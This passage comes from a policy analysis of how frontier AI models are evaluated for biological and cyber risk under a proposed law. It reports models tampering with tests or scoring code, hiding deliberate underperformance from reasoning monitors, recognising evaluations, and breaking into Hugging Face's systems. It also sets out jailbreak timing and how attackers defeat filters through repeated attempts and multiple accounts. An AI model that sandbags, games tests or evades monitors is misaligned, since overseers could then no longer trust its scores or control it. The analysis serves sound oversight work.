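An uplift trial in a laboratory is the most direct of the four methods. Between June and August 2025, Active Site, another nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest such trial so far. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks.

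The team recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

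The five tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using only harmless materials. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main measure, which the team registered in advance, was how many participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

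Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's rate is taken as 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a completion rate with models of anywhere from below 2% to about 17%. Only nine people succeeded in total, which is too few to show much about whether models helped.

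Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in a further analysis. They estimated that models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This is weaker evidence than the registered comparison because they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

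The trial found no sign of a large uplift, and a fivefold effect on the core sequence would almost certainly have shown up. But the trial could have missed a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. People who cite the trial as proof that AI doesn't help novices, or cite the 1.4 as proof that it does, are therefore claiming more than the trial can support.

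Some detailed results suggest the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). When the team divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

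The trial also made the job easier than it would be in real life. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials, and received ready-made inputs for some tasks, so mistakes from earlier tasks did not carry over to those. The success rates in both groups probably overstate what a novice could do alone.

### How many people a trial needs

The trial was too small because the team expected many more people to succeed than did. It assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core sequence. Outside experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Under either forecast, models would have more than doubled the success rate.

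If p₀ is the success rate without the model and p₁ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of reporting a difference when there isn't one at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its statistical power). For a rise from 5% to 10%, the term in square brackets is 0.1375 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so n is about 430.

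| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 5% | 15% | about 140 |
| 5% | 20% | about 72 |
| 5% | 25% | about 46 |

A one-sided test, which only looks for an improvement and which Hong and colleagues used, would need about a fifth fewer people.

Active Site's trial was therefore about the right size to detect a rise from 5% to 20%. Detecting a doubling, from 5% to 10%, would take about 860 people in total, more than five times as many. Trials can't realistically detect very small increases. The hypothetical officials in the section on thresholds would tolerate a rise of only half a percentage point, and detecting that from a baseline of 5% would take about 31,000 people per group.

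A large effect would still be worth knowing about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters considered a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. A trial with fewer than 50 people per group could detect an effect that large if the baseline success rate were 5%.

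A law that required only "an uplift trial" would encourage small trials, because a developer could test 20 people, find no significant difference, and truthfully report it. The law should instead set the largest uplift it will accept and require the trial to rule out anything larger. For example, it could require the upper end of the 95% confidence interval to be below a rise of five percentage points. If 5% of participants succeeded without the model, the trial would need about 300 people per group for a model that gave no help to have an 80% chance of passing.

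Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 860 participants would cost about $10.7 million, and probably less, since many of the costs are fixed. Money is not the main obstacle for a large developer. Active Site's trial also took four people more than a year of full-time work, and METR's author considers skilled staff harder to find than money.

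Developers release models much faster than these trials can be run, so a trial for every release is impractical. The METR author proposes shared trials about twice a year, each covering several models, with written tests for releases in between. That seems the best use of trials under a mandate, because each one would show how far the written tests can be trusted. The proposal works only if developers can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, which they can't do once they have published its weights.

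Even a regular programme like this would cover only part of the threat. Active Site tested novices, while a threshold for novel weapons concerns experts. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define in research nobody has done before.

### Why good scores didn't carry over to the laboratory

Models that outscored virologists on written tests did not clearly help novices in the lab. The usual explanation is that lab work requires hands-on skill. Text can't show someone how firmly to press a pipette or what healthy cells look like, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. So many participants initially failed the pipetting test that the team added an easier standard on the second day to let them move on.

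*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), by researchers at SecureBio, argues that people exaggerate this barrier. It separates basic techniques, which a beginner can learn in days or weeks, from expert judgement, which takes years, and argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic techniques. The trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive, which the planners had expected to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. But few people in either group completed all the tasks, even after eight weeks with a good laboratory.

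Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined this in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) by reading participants' chats and notebooks from the DNA assembly task. By the original count, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but many had also asked for the wrong ones and used them. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

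Success at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) under the original count. The higher figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, because the people who found a workable plan were probably more capable than the rest. Even so, about half of those who requested materials failed at a step that needs no manual skill.

Novices may also not know how to use a model well. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices who had help from similar models, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could provide. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the group with models never uploaded a photo of their work. But Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that heavier users did better at growing cells, which counts against the idea that more prompting would have solved the problem.

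The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If bad advice was the main cause, uplift should grow as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they identified and cope better with poorly written prompts. If a lack of hands-on skill was the main cause, better text will help less. Repeating the trial with current models could show which explanation is right, but as of December nobody appears to have published a laboratory uplift trial with 2026 models, so the best laboratory evidence about novices concerns models more than a year old.

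### What Anthropic concluded about its 2026 models

Anthropic has to make release decisions without that evidence. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known types of chemical and biological weapons, but judged that the model did not cross CB-2, the threshold for novel ones. Anthropic considered the model close to that threshold. It called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

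*Section 2* shows the kinds of evidence behind such judgements. Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the VCT, compared with 48.3% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic also used longer automated virology tasks, the plan-writing trial and a DNA design test. Mythos Preview could meet either of the DNA design test's two requirements, but could not reliably meet both together. All of these are written or computer tests, so Anthropic's evidence on CB-1 has the same weakness as the benchmarks.

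The most relevant evidence for CB-2 may be a test run with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, in which a model has to work out how biological sequences relate to their function. On average, Mythos Preview did better than three-quarters of a comparison group drawn from the top American specialists in machine learning for biology, and it was the first model to nearly match the leading experts. CB-2 is about replacing rare specialists, so a comparison with real specialists is the right kind of evidence. But the test covers only one of the many skills a team would need to make a new weapon.

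Anthropic partly relies on comparisons with its most capable model to assess less capable ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one. Anthropic considers Sonnet 5 to provide limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop biological weapons, though it is uncertain about this. Comparing models saves work, but it carries over any mistake in the assessment of the stronger model. An outside evaluator should examine that assessment most closely, since several later releases may depend on it.

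### Small models built for biology

All of these tests are for general-purpose models. Biologists also use specialised models, often called biological design tools, which learn from genetic sequences or protein structures instead of ordinary text. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes. Sixteen of the designs became working viruses that infect bacteria. Those viruses are useful for research and medicine, but a similar ability to design viruses that infect people would be a serious danger.

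A relatively small model can do this kind of work, so a compute threshold is likely to miss it. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) shows how little computing some biological tools need. Researchers from UK AISI and SecureBio gave four AI agents training data, a description of a published tool, and 12 hours on a single graphics processor to build and train their own version. The average attempt cost about $13 to $31, depending on the tool.

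All four agents roughly matched a commercial molecule-design tool whose code is secret. In reproducing a well-known protein-design tool, Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5% of the original's score with the full paper and 101% with only the abstract. No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to only because it had built a lookup table of known structures.

The scores cover one narrow function of each tool, so beating the original on that measure doesn't mean the agent built a better tool. The agents may also have reproduced public code from their training data, though this is less likely to explain the result for the commercial tool, whose code was never public. Muthupandiyan and colleagues warn that publishing a description of a tool could undermine attempts to limit who can use it.

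One processor running for 12 hours at 10^14 operations a second, a generous estimate, performs about 4×10^18 operations. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is more than 20 million times higher. Lowering the threshold wouldn't bring these tools under the bill, because it covers only general-purpose models. A threshold low enough to include them would also cover a huge number of harmless ones. Revenue tests would miss many of the tools too, because universities and nonprofits build them.

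A law could instead cover specialised models based on what they can design or the data they were trained on, such as detailed data on viruses that infect people. Evaluators would then need tests for each type of tool, using harmless viruses or proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones. For frontier models, they could add a test like ReproBAIT to the standard set to check whether an agent can build a design tool that its user couldn't otherwise get.

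## Getting a model to show its full ability

The cyber and biology scores in the last two sections depend on how hard the evaluators tried. Breaking into a test network shows that a model can do it, but a failure may mean that the model lacks the skill, ran out of computing budget, had the wrong tools or refused the task. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds. OpenAI also describes its own test results for GPT-6 Astra as lower bounds, and says that longer runs, more prompting, fine-tuning or different agent software might have brought out more ability.

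No number of failed attempts proves that a model can't do something. This is a problem for a mandate, because regulators mostly want an upper bound on what a model can do. For example, they want to know that it can't help a gang shut down a hospital. Better elicitation makes a low score more believable but never makes it certain that the model lacks the ability.

A test result sets a lower bound on a model's ability only if the model's success was genuine. CAISI reports that METR caught models raising their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code. OpenAI reports that in one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned browser flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and exploited that instead.

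### What a bigger budget buys

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, UK AISI researchers measured how much the computing budget matters. Besides their cyber tests, they ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five other benchmarks, with far more computing than evaluators usually allow. When a model's working memory filled up, it wrote a summary and carried on. It could submit up to 999 answers to each task, and in half of the attempts it was told after each answer whether that answer was right.

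| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the experiment | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
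| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The same models did much better on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath just because they could work for longer, though the gains varied widely and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference. A law that set one budget for every test would therefore waste money on some tests and stop others too early.

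Cyber tests seem to be among those that evaluators stop before models reach their best scores. On UK AISI's capture-the-flag puzzles, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On the simulated company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and the newer version of Mythos Preview at a high one.

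Extra answers raised scores on all five of the other benchmarks, by between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it didn't. A user who couldn't pick out the correct answer would gain less than 9.3 points, because a task counted as solved if any of the answers was correct.

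The number of retries a test should allow therefore depends on the threat model. An attacker with a copy of the target software can see immediately whether an exploit works, so a cyber test should normally give the model that feedback. Someone following a model's laboratory advice may not learn for weeks that it was wrong.

### Tools and refusals

A model needs software around it, called a scaffold, to run commands, browse the web and keep track of a long task. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. On the easiest questions, changing the scaffold moved the score of Anthropic's small model Haiku by more than 10 points, and most models showed larger gaps at the next difficulty level. The paper also cites earlier researchers who found a gap of roughly 30 points for a single model.

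The scaffold that did better on easy questions sometimes did worse on hard ones, so evaluators can't just find the best scaffold and always use it. They also can't expect the choice of scaffold to matter less as models improve, because among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones were more sensitive to it on the harder questions.

Refusals can also turn a high score into a low one. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge and set the warning level at the expert score of 80%. Astra scored well below that, at 63.33%, the equivalent of 38 correct answers. But it had refused or sidestepped many questions, and if all of those count as correct, its score is 90%. SecureBio excludes refused questions, which would make the score about 86% (38 of 44). Whether Astra reaches the warning level therefore depends on how the evaluator treats refusals, and a rule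 would have to say which method to use.

A helpful-only version avoids this guesswork, but it doesn't always score higher. On a test of predicting how a protein works, the released Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35. On a test of which animal cells certain viruses can enter, the helpful-only version scored slightly higher, 0.45 against 0.42. Evaluators should run both and report the higher score, as OpenAI did for the protein test.

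### Models that underperform on purpose

Bigger budgets and better tools won't help if a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. Sandbagging is more dangerous when a model can detect that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, because it could then do badly on the test and well afterwards. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that some models already reason about how to respond strategically when they detect a test.

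A model can sandbag, or score below its true ability, without scheming. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) points out that a developer who tries to make a model forget dangerous knowledge may only hide that knowledge, and that a dishonest developer could train a model to fail the tests. A mandate gives developers more reason to do this if a high score leads to costly safeguards or a delayed release.

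Evaluators usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports a rate of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. In 2026 Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn runs and which tests models for deception, found rates of 27.7% for GPT-5.5 and 41.1% for Astra at the same reasoning setting, and 50.6% for Astra at its highest setting. Hobbhahn's two figures come from different models, so they don't measure how fast awareness grew in any one of them. The counts also miss cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't write that down.

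More realistic tests may reduce the problem. When OpenAI replayed about 54,000 real coding tasks from its own staff, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them. That rate is much lower than in Apollo's tests but far above the 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models.

Models seem to behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed evaluation awareness and decreased when they added it. But this doesn't show that any model has lowered its own cyber or biology score to avoid restrictions.

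The obvious way to catch sandbagging, reading the model's reasoning, is getting less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one experiment, OpenAI told both models to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to hide this, a monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's sandbagging but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

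Astra did not hide its sandbagging when OpenAI only mentioned the monitor, so the result shows that Astra can hide it, not that it is inclined to. But in December 2025 Taylor and colleagues thought basic monitoring would probably catch the models of the time, and nine months later that was no longer a safe assumption.

Taylor and colleagues tested whether skilled people could find sandbagging without relying on written reasoning. One team prepared five altered versions of an open-weight model. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers using prompts, records of the tests and the models' internal activity. They classified one model correctly and mislabeled all three honest ones as sandbaggers.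 With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task did restore the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also raised the scores of some honest models, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This hardly matters for a capability evaluation, because the evaluator needs to know the model's best score, not why the earlier score was low.

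However, the demonstration had to come from the same task. Fine-tuning on other tasks, or on examples that discourage refusals, didn't restore performance. Correct examples are easy to write for a question set. For a 32-step network attack, someone would have to record a complete successful attack, and for a flaw nobody has found, no example exists. A model that developed sandbagging by itself might also be harder to fix than one that researchers trained to respond to a password.

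Redwood Research has similar doubts about current tests of whether models can act covertly. It thinks models probably recognise these tests and could plausibly sandbag undetected, and that evaluators may not be drawing out the models' full ability.

### What access evaluators need, and what they have had

The table lists the technical access that good elicitation requires. The last column gives examples from 2025 and 2026, not a full survey.

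| Access | What it makes possible | Who reported having it |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only version | Measuring ability without refusals | SecureBio, for Astra |
| Filters switched off | Seeing answers that the product would block | SecureBio, for Astra; CAISI, for the American models it compared with GLM-5.2; Active Site, for its 2025 laboratory trial |
| Visible reasoning | Seeing why an attempt failed, and whether the model cheated or suspected a test | Apollo, for Astra, on two days out of three; UK AISI, for Astra, with gaps |
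| Fine-tuning | Removing refusals and sandbagging | Taylor and colleagues, on an open-weight model |
| Model internals | Looking for signs of deception that the model doesn't write down | Taylor and colleagues, on an open-weight model |
| Earlier checkpoints (versions saved during development) | Finding out when an ability or a bad habit appeared | UK AISI, for two versions of Mythos Preview |
| Computing time | Running long attempts and repeating them | UK AISI, up to 100 million tokens per attempt |

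Evaluators had the least access to what they need most when a model may be sandbagging. OpenAI's accounts of SecureBio, Apollo and UK AISI's tests of Astra mention neither fine-tuning nor access to the model's internals. SecureBio had a helpful-only version but took its virology scores from the ordinary pre-release version. UK AISI found that summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing for up to 80% of long simulated cyberattacks, and it ran out of time to test how well monitors could follow Astra during long tasks that involve tools. Apollo had never seen GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

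Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need access to model internals because models can detect when they are being tested (evaluation awareness). It also wants to test models during training. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test. Apollo argues that testing only the final version could not have caught this, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluations, so it would benefit from a rule requiring such tests, but its argument fits what happened.

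Developers reasonably object that model internals and training records are among their most valuable secrets. Apollo Research suggests that an outsider could review them and report only its conclusion, though it concedes that developers understand their own training runs better than an outsider could. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a few members of the evaluator's team see the most sensitive material at the developer's offices, under a strict confidentiality agreement. If even that would reveal too much, the developer could fine-tune the model on examples chosen by the evaluator and return it for testing.

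### Knowing when the effort fell short

An evaluator can't know how well a future attacker will do, but some signs show that its own effort was too small. The easiest to check is whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* estimates this from the score at the full budget B and at half of it:

slope = [score(B) − score(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

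The slope is the gain to expect from a token budget ten times larger, if the score keeps rising at the same rate. The researchers treat a slope under one percentage point as levelling off. If a model solves 40% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million, the slope is about 10 points, and the evaluator has clearly stopped too early. A flat curve is less conclusive, since a different scaffold might still raise the score.

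The developer's own results are another check on a third-party evaluation. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a browser's source code, web access and up to 64 additional agents working in parallel. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but on a version of the browser that lacked some of its normal protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In Irregular's tests, Astra had no access to the public internet and never beat a fully hardened target. The two companies may define "hardened" differently, but a regulator relying on Irregular's tests alone would probably have underestimated the model.

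The comparison is less useful if the developer didn't try hard either. The evaluator could then rerun a random tenth of the tasks with ten times the budget, ideally with a second team that chooses its own prompts and tools. If most attempts use their full budget, this would roughly double the computing bill. A large improvement on the sample would mean the main score is too low.

Real attackers have some advantages that no evaluator can match, because they are numerous, can keep trying for months, and will have tools that don't exist yet. But an evaluator with a helpful-only version of the model doesn't have to spend any time getting past refusals and filters, which partly makes up for a short test. This advantage disappears if the attacker has stolen the model's weights or the developer has published them, since the attacker can then remove the refusals by fine-tuning. For that threat, an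 evaluation without fine-tuning is weaker than the attack it is supposed to predict.

AISI therefore suggests testing again after release when a developer adds tools or a fine-tuning service, or when outside advances let users get more out of the model. A regulator could also record each time users do something with a model that an evaluator had reported it could not do. After a few years, that record would show the regulator which evaluators' low scores it can trust.

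### A minimum standard

*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's ability that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. A rule could require at least the following for any finding that a model is below a threshold:

- Scores at several budgets up to a stated maximum, in tokens and in money, with the slope at the maximum. Comparisons between models should use the same budgets.
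- Results from at least two scaffolds, including the developer's best one. The higher score counts.
- Results from the ordinary model and a helpful-only version, both with filters off, and the number of refusals.
- The developer's own best result on the same or a similar test, with its prompts, tools and budget. If the evaluator scored lower, it should use the developer's result or explain why it doesn't.
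- Fine-tuning on a few correct examples for at least a sample of the tasks.
- How often the model's reasoning mentioned a test, and how often the reasoning was missing or unreadable.
- A list of the access the evaluator asked for and didn't get, the days it had, and the tests it couldn't finish. This should appear beside the score.

Apollo did something like the last item when it tested Astra. It had only three days, and the model often recognised the tests, so Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. Under a mandate, if a developer withholds access, the regulator should not accept a low score as a reason for lighter safeguards.

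Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could include these details in the minimum requirements for assessments without Congress having to write them into a statute, and could then raise the budgets as models and prices change.

The standard would add work for evaluators, who are already strained by soaring computing costs and the pace of AI development, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). But they need to meet the full standard only when a model scores low. Once a model has genuinely crossed a threshold, more elicitation could only raise its score, so the evaluator can stop and spend the remaining budget on tests where the model still appears safe.

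## Testing the safeguards, and models released with open weights

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it had placed the model at its Critical level for cyberattacks. A developer can defend such a release if the product's safeguards keep the dangerous ability away from people who would misuse it. The capability result determines how strong those safeguards have to be. In the five-step example from the section on thresholds, the model that helps with every step adds 7.5 percentage points to an actor's chance of success, and the officials would tolerate an increase of half a point. The safeguards would have to stop at least 93% of the actors who try to use the model (1 − 0.5/7.5), assuming that those they stop get no help at all. An evaluator would need to test the model's ability to work out that percentage, and test the safeguards to find out whether the product reaches it.

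A regulator also can't infer the strength of a model's safeguards from its capability, or the reverse. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models' scores on a science benchmark with how well they resisted attackers in a public competition. The benchmark scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The strength of a product's safeguards seems to depend mostly on how much work the company put into them.

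Developers usually combine several safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests and add filters, often smaller AI models, that check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. They monitor accounts for suspicious patterns and close some of them. They may also restrict the most dangerous abilities to users whose identity and work they have checked. These safeguards tend to fail together, because they often misclassify the same requests as harmless. Three safeguards that each stopped 90% of harmful requests would therefore usually let through more than the one in a thousand expected if they failed independently.

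### How to measure a safeguard

UK AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. For biological misuse, its experts needed 10 minutes with one leading system and more than seven hours with another released six months later. They found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, and the answers they got were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

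Seven hours is a big improvement, and UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. But at an assumed $200 an hour, seven hours of expert time costs $1,400, and the hypothetical gang with $50,000 could pay for 250 hours. The measure also depends on who the experts are. If they find nothing in 40 hours, the evaluator should report "more than 40 hours", since they might have succeeded with more time.

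The strength of safeguards varies greatly by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content in UK AISI's tests. A mandate that covers both biological weapons and cyberattacks therefore needs a separate safeguard test for each. Cyber misuse is probably harder to block, because defenders make many of the same requests as attackers.

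Evaluators can also measure the share of harmful requests that a product blocks. The result depends on which requests they choose. CAISI gave GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits. A small test also leaves the failure rate uncertain. If a product blocks all of 30 requests, its true failure rate could still be nearly 10% (at 95% confidence). To support a claim that it blocks at least 99%, an evaluator would need about 300 requests with no failures.

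Evaluators also have to count the legitimate requests that a product wrongly refuses, because otherwise a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score. Suppose a company receives a million biology requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The filter blocks 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so only about one in a hundred blocked requests is harmful.

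The last measure is how long the developer takes to repair a failure. Suppose an attacker needs seven hours to find a general failure, can use it until the developer repairs it, and then starts looking for another that is just as hard to find. If repairs take four hours, an attacker who never stops can use a failure about 36% of the time (4/11). If they take 30 days, the figure is about 99%. Evaluators should therefore report a failure to the developer, time the repair, and then test the safeguards again.

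### A filter that blocks 99%

Suppose each harmful request has an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter. After n attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

Someone who tried once a minute would have an even chance of success after little more than an hour.

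If the developer closes any account after five blocked requests, the user's chance of getting a harmful answer before losing the account falls to 4.9%, and someone who needs ten separate answers has almost no chance. But a user who can open 20 accounts gets 100 attempts, which brings the chance back to 63%. The effectiveness of account monitoring therefore depends on the checks on new accounts, and a safeguard evaluation should test those checks as well.

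Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures. An attacker who finds a way past the filter that works on many requests no longer faces a 99% block rate, and would not be detected by a rule that counts blocked requests. Monitoring therefore has to cover the model's answers as well as the blocked requests. The 99% figure is most informative about casual users, and the number of hours experts need to get past the safeguards is a better guide to the risk from determined attackers.

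The five-block rule would also hurt honest users. If the filter wrongly blocked 1% of legitimate requests, a biologist who asked 50 questions a day would lose their account after about ten working days. The developer could count only the blocks within a single day, which would give attackers more attempts, or have staff review each account before closing it, which would be expensive.

### Access for vetted users

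Restricted access avoids part of this trade-off by applying different rules to the biologist than to an anonymous user. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of general release and offered it to selected organisations for defensive security work. A developer can widen access in stages, for example starting with a few organisations that protect critical systems, then adding verified professionals, and then the public with every filter on. Staging gives defenders time to find and repair flaws, and the developer can stop if something goes wrong.

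An evaluator can test such a scheme by applying under a false identity, checking what an approved user can do, and measuring how fast the developer cuts off a stolen account. Theft is likely to matter more as access widens. If 100 organisations each have 50 users, and one account in a thousand is stolen every year, attackers would get about five accounts with relaxed filters each year.

Someone also has to choose which defenders get early access. A developer that picks its largest customers will leave out small hospitals and the volunteers who maintain widely used software. A law could set the criteria, and probably should if early access becomes the main way defenders prepare.

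### When anyone can download the model

Most of these safeguards stop working when a developer publishes a model's weights. The filters, monitoring and access rules run on the developer's servers, so they don't protect a copy on someone else's machine. Users can cheaply remove the trained refusals. The developer can't recall the copies people already have or fix weaknesses in them. AISI describes the risk from publishing a highly cyber-capable model as "persistent and irreversible".

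For an open-weight model, the evaluator should assume that there are no safeguards. It should remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it on the tasks in the threat model, and finish testing before the developer publishes the weights. It should also add a safety margin to the result, because people will keep building better tools for the model and nobody can withdraw it.

The tests of recent Chinese models fell short of this. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but left the model's trained refusals in place, as in its capability tests, so it considers its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. CAISI published its report three weeks after GLM-5.2 was released. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 four days before the planned release of its weights, but the assessment was preliminary and covered only cyber. Moonshot, the developer,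 then released the weights, according to TechInformed.

Developers can try to make the model itself less dangerous. UK AISI reports early evidence that removing harmful material from the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving useful ones, though it is unclear how precisely this works. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models before releasing them. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, says removing harmful material from the training data is a good balance between cost and effectiveness, "but it's not perfect". An evaluator could measure how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the missing ability.

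DeepSeek briefly published a rule for deciding when to withhold weights. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) describes the policy, which appeared on the company's website on 3 December and was gone the next day. DeepSeek would test every model intended for open release without the safeguards of its online service, then sort it into one of three levels:

- L1 models score below the best existing open-weight model, and DeepSeek can publish them after a routine evaluation.
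- L2 models match or beat the best open-weight model but remain below the frontier. They need a further analysis of whether they would cross set limits on risk.
- L3 models match or beat the frontier in some area of risk. DeepSeek would not publish their weights unless the analysis showed an adequate safety margin, recorded internally.

Testing without the service's safeguards is the right approach. But the levels depend on a moving baseline, so an ability that puts a model at L3 today would eventually put it at L1. Outsiders also could not check a margin that exists only in the company's records.

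An outright ban on open weights would prevent some beneficial uses. Hospitals and researchers can run such models without sending their data to anyone, and some safety research requires the weights. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### How far open models trail

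Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding when the best closed models had the same score as today's best open model. Epoch AI found that the lag on its general index of ability has averaged four months since January 2026. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its other estimates.

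| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
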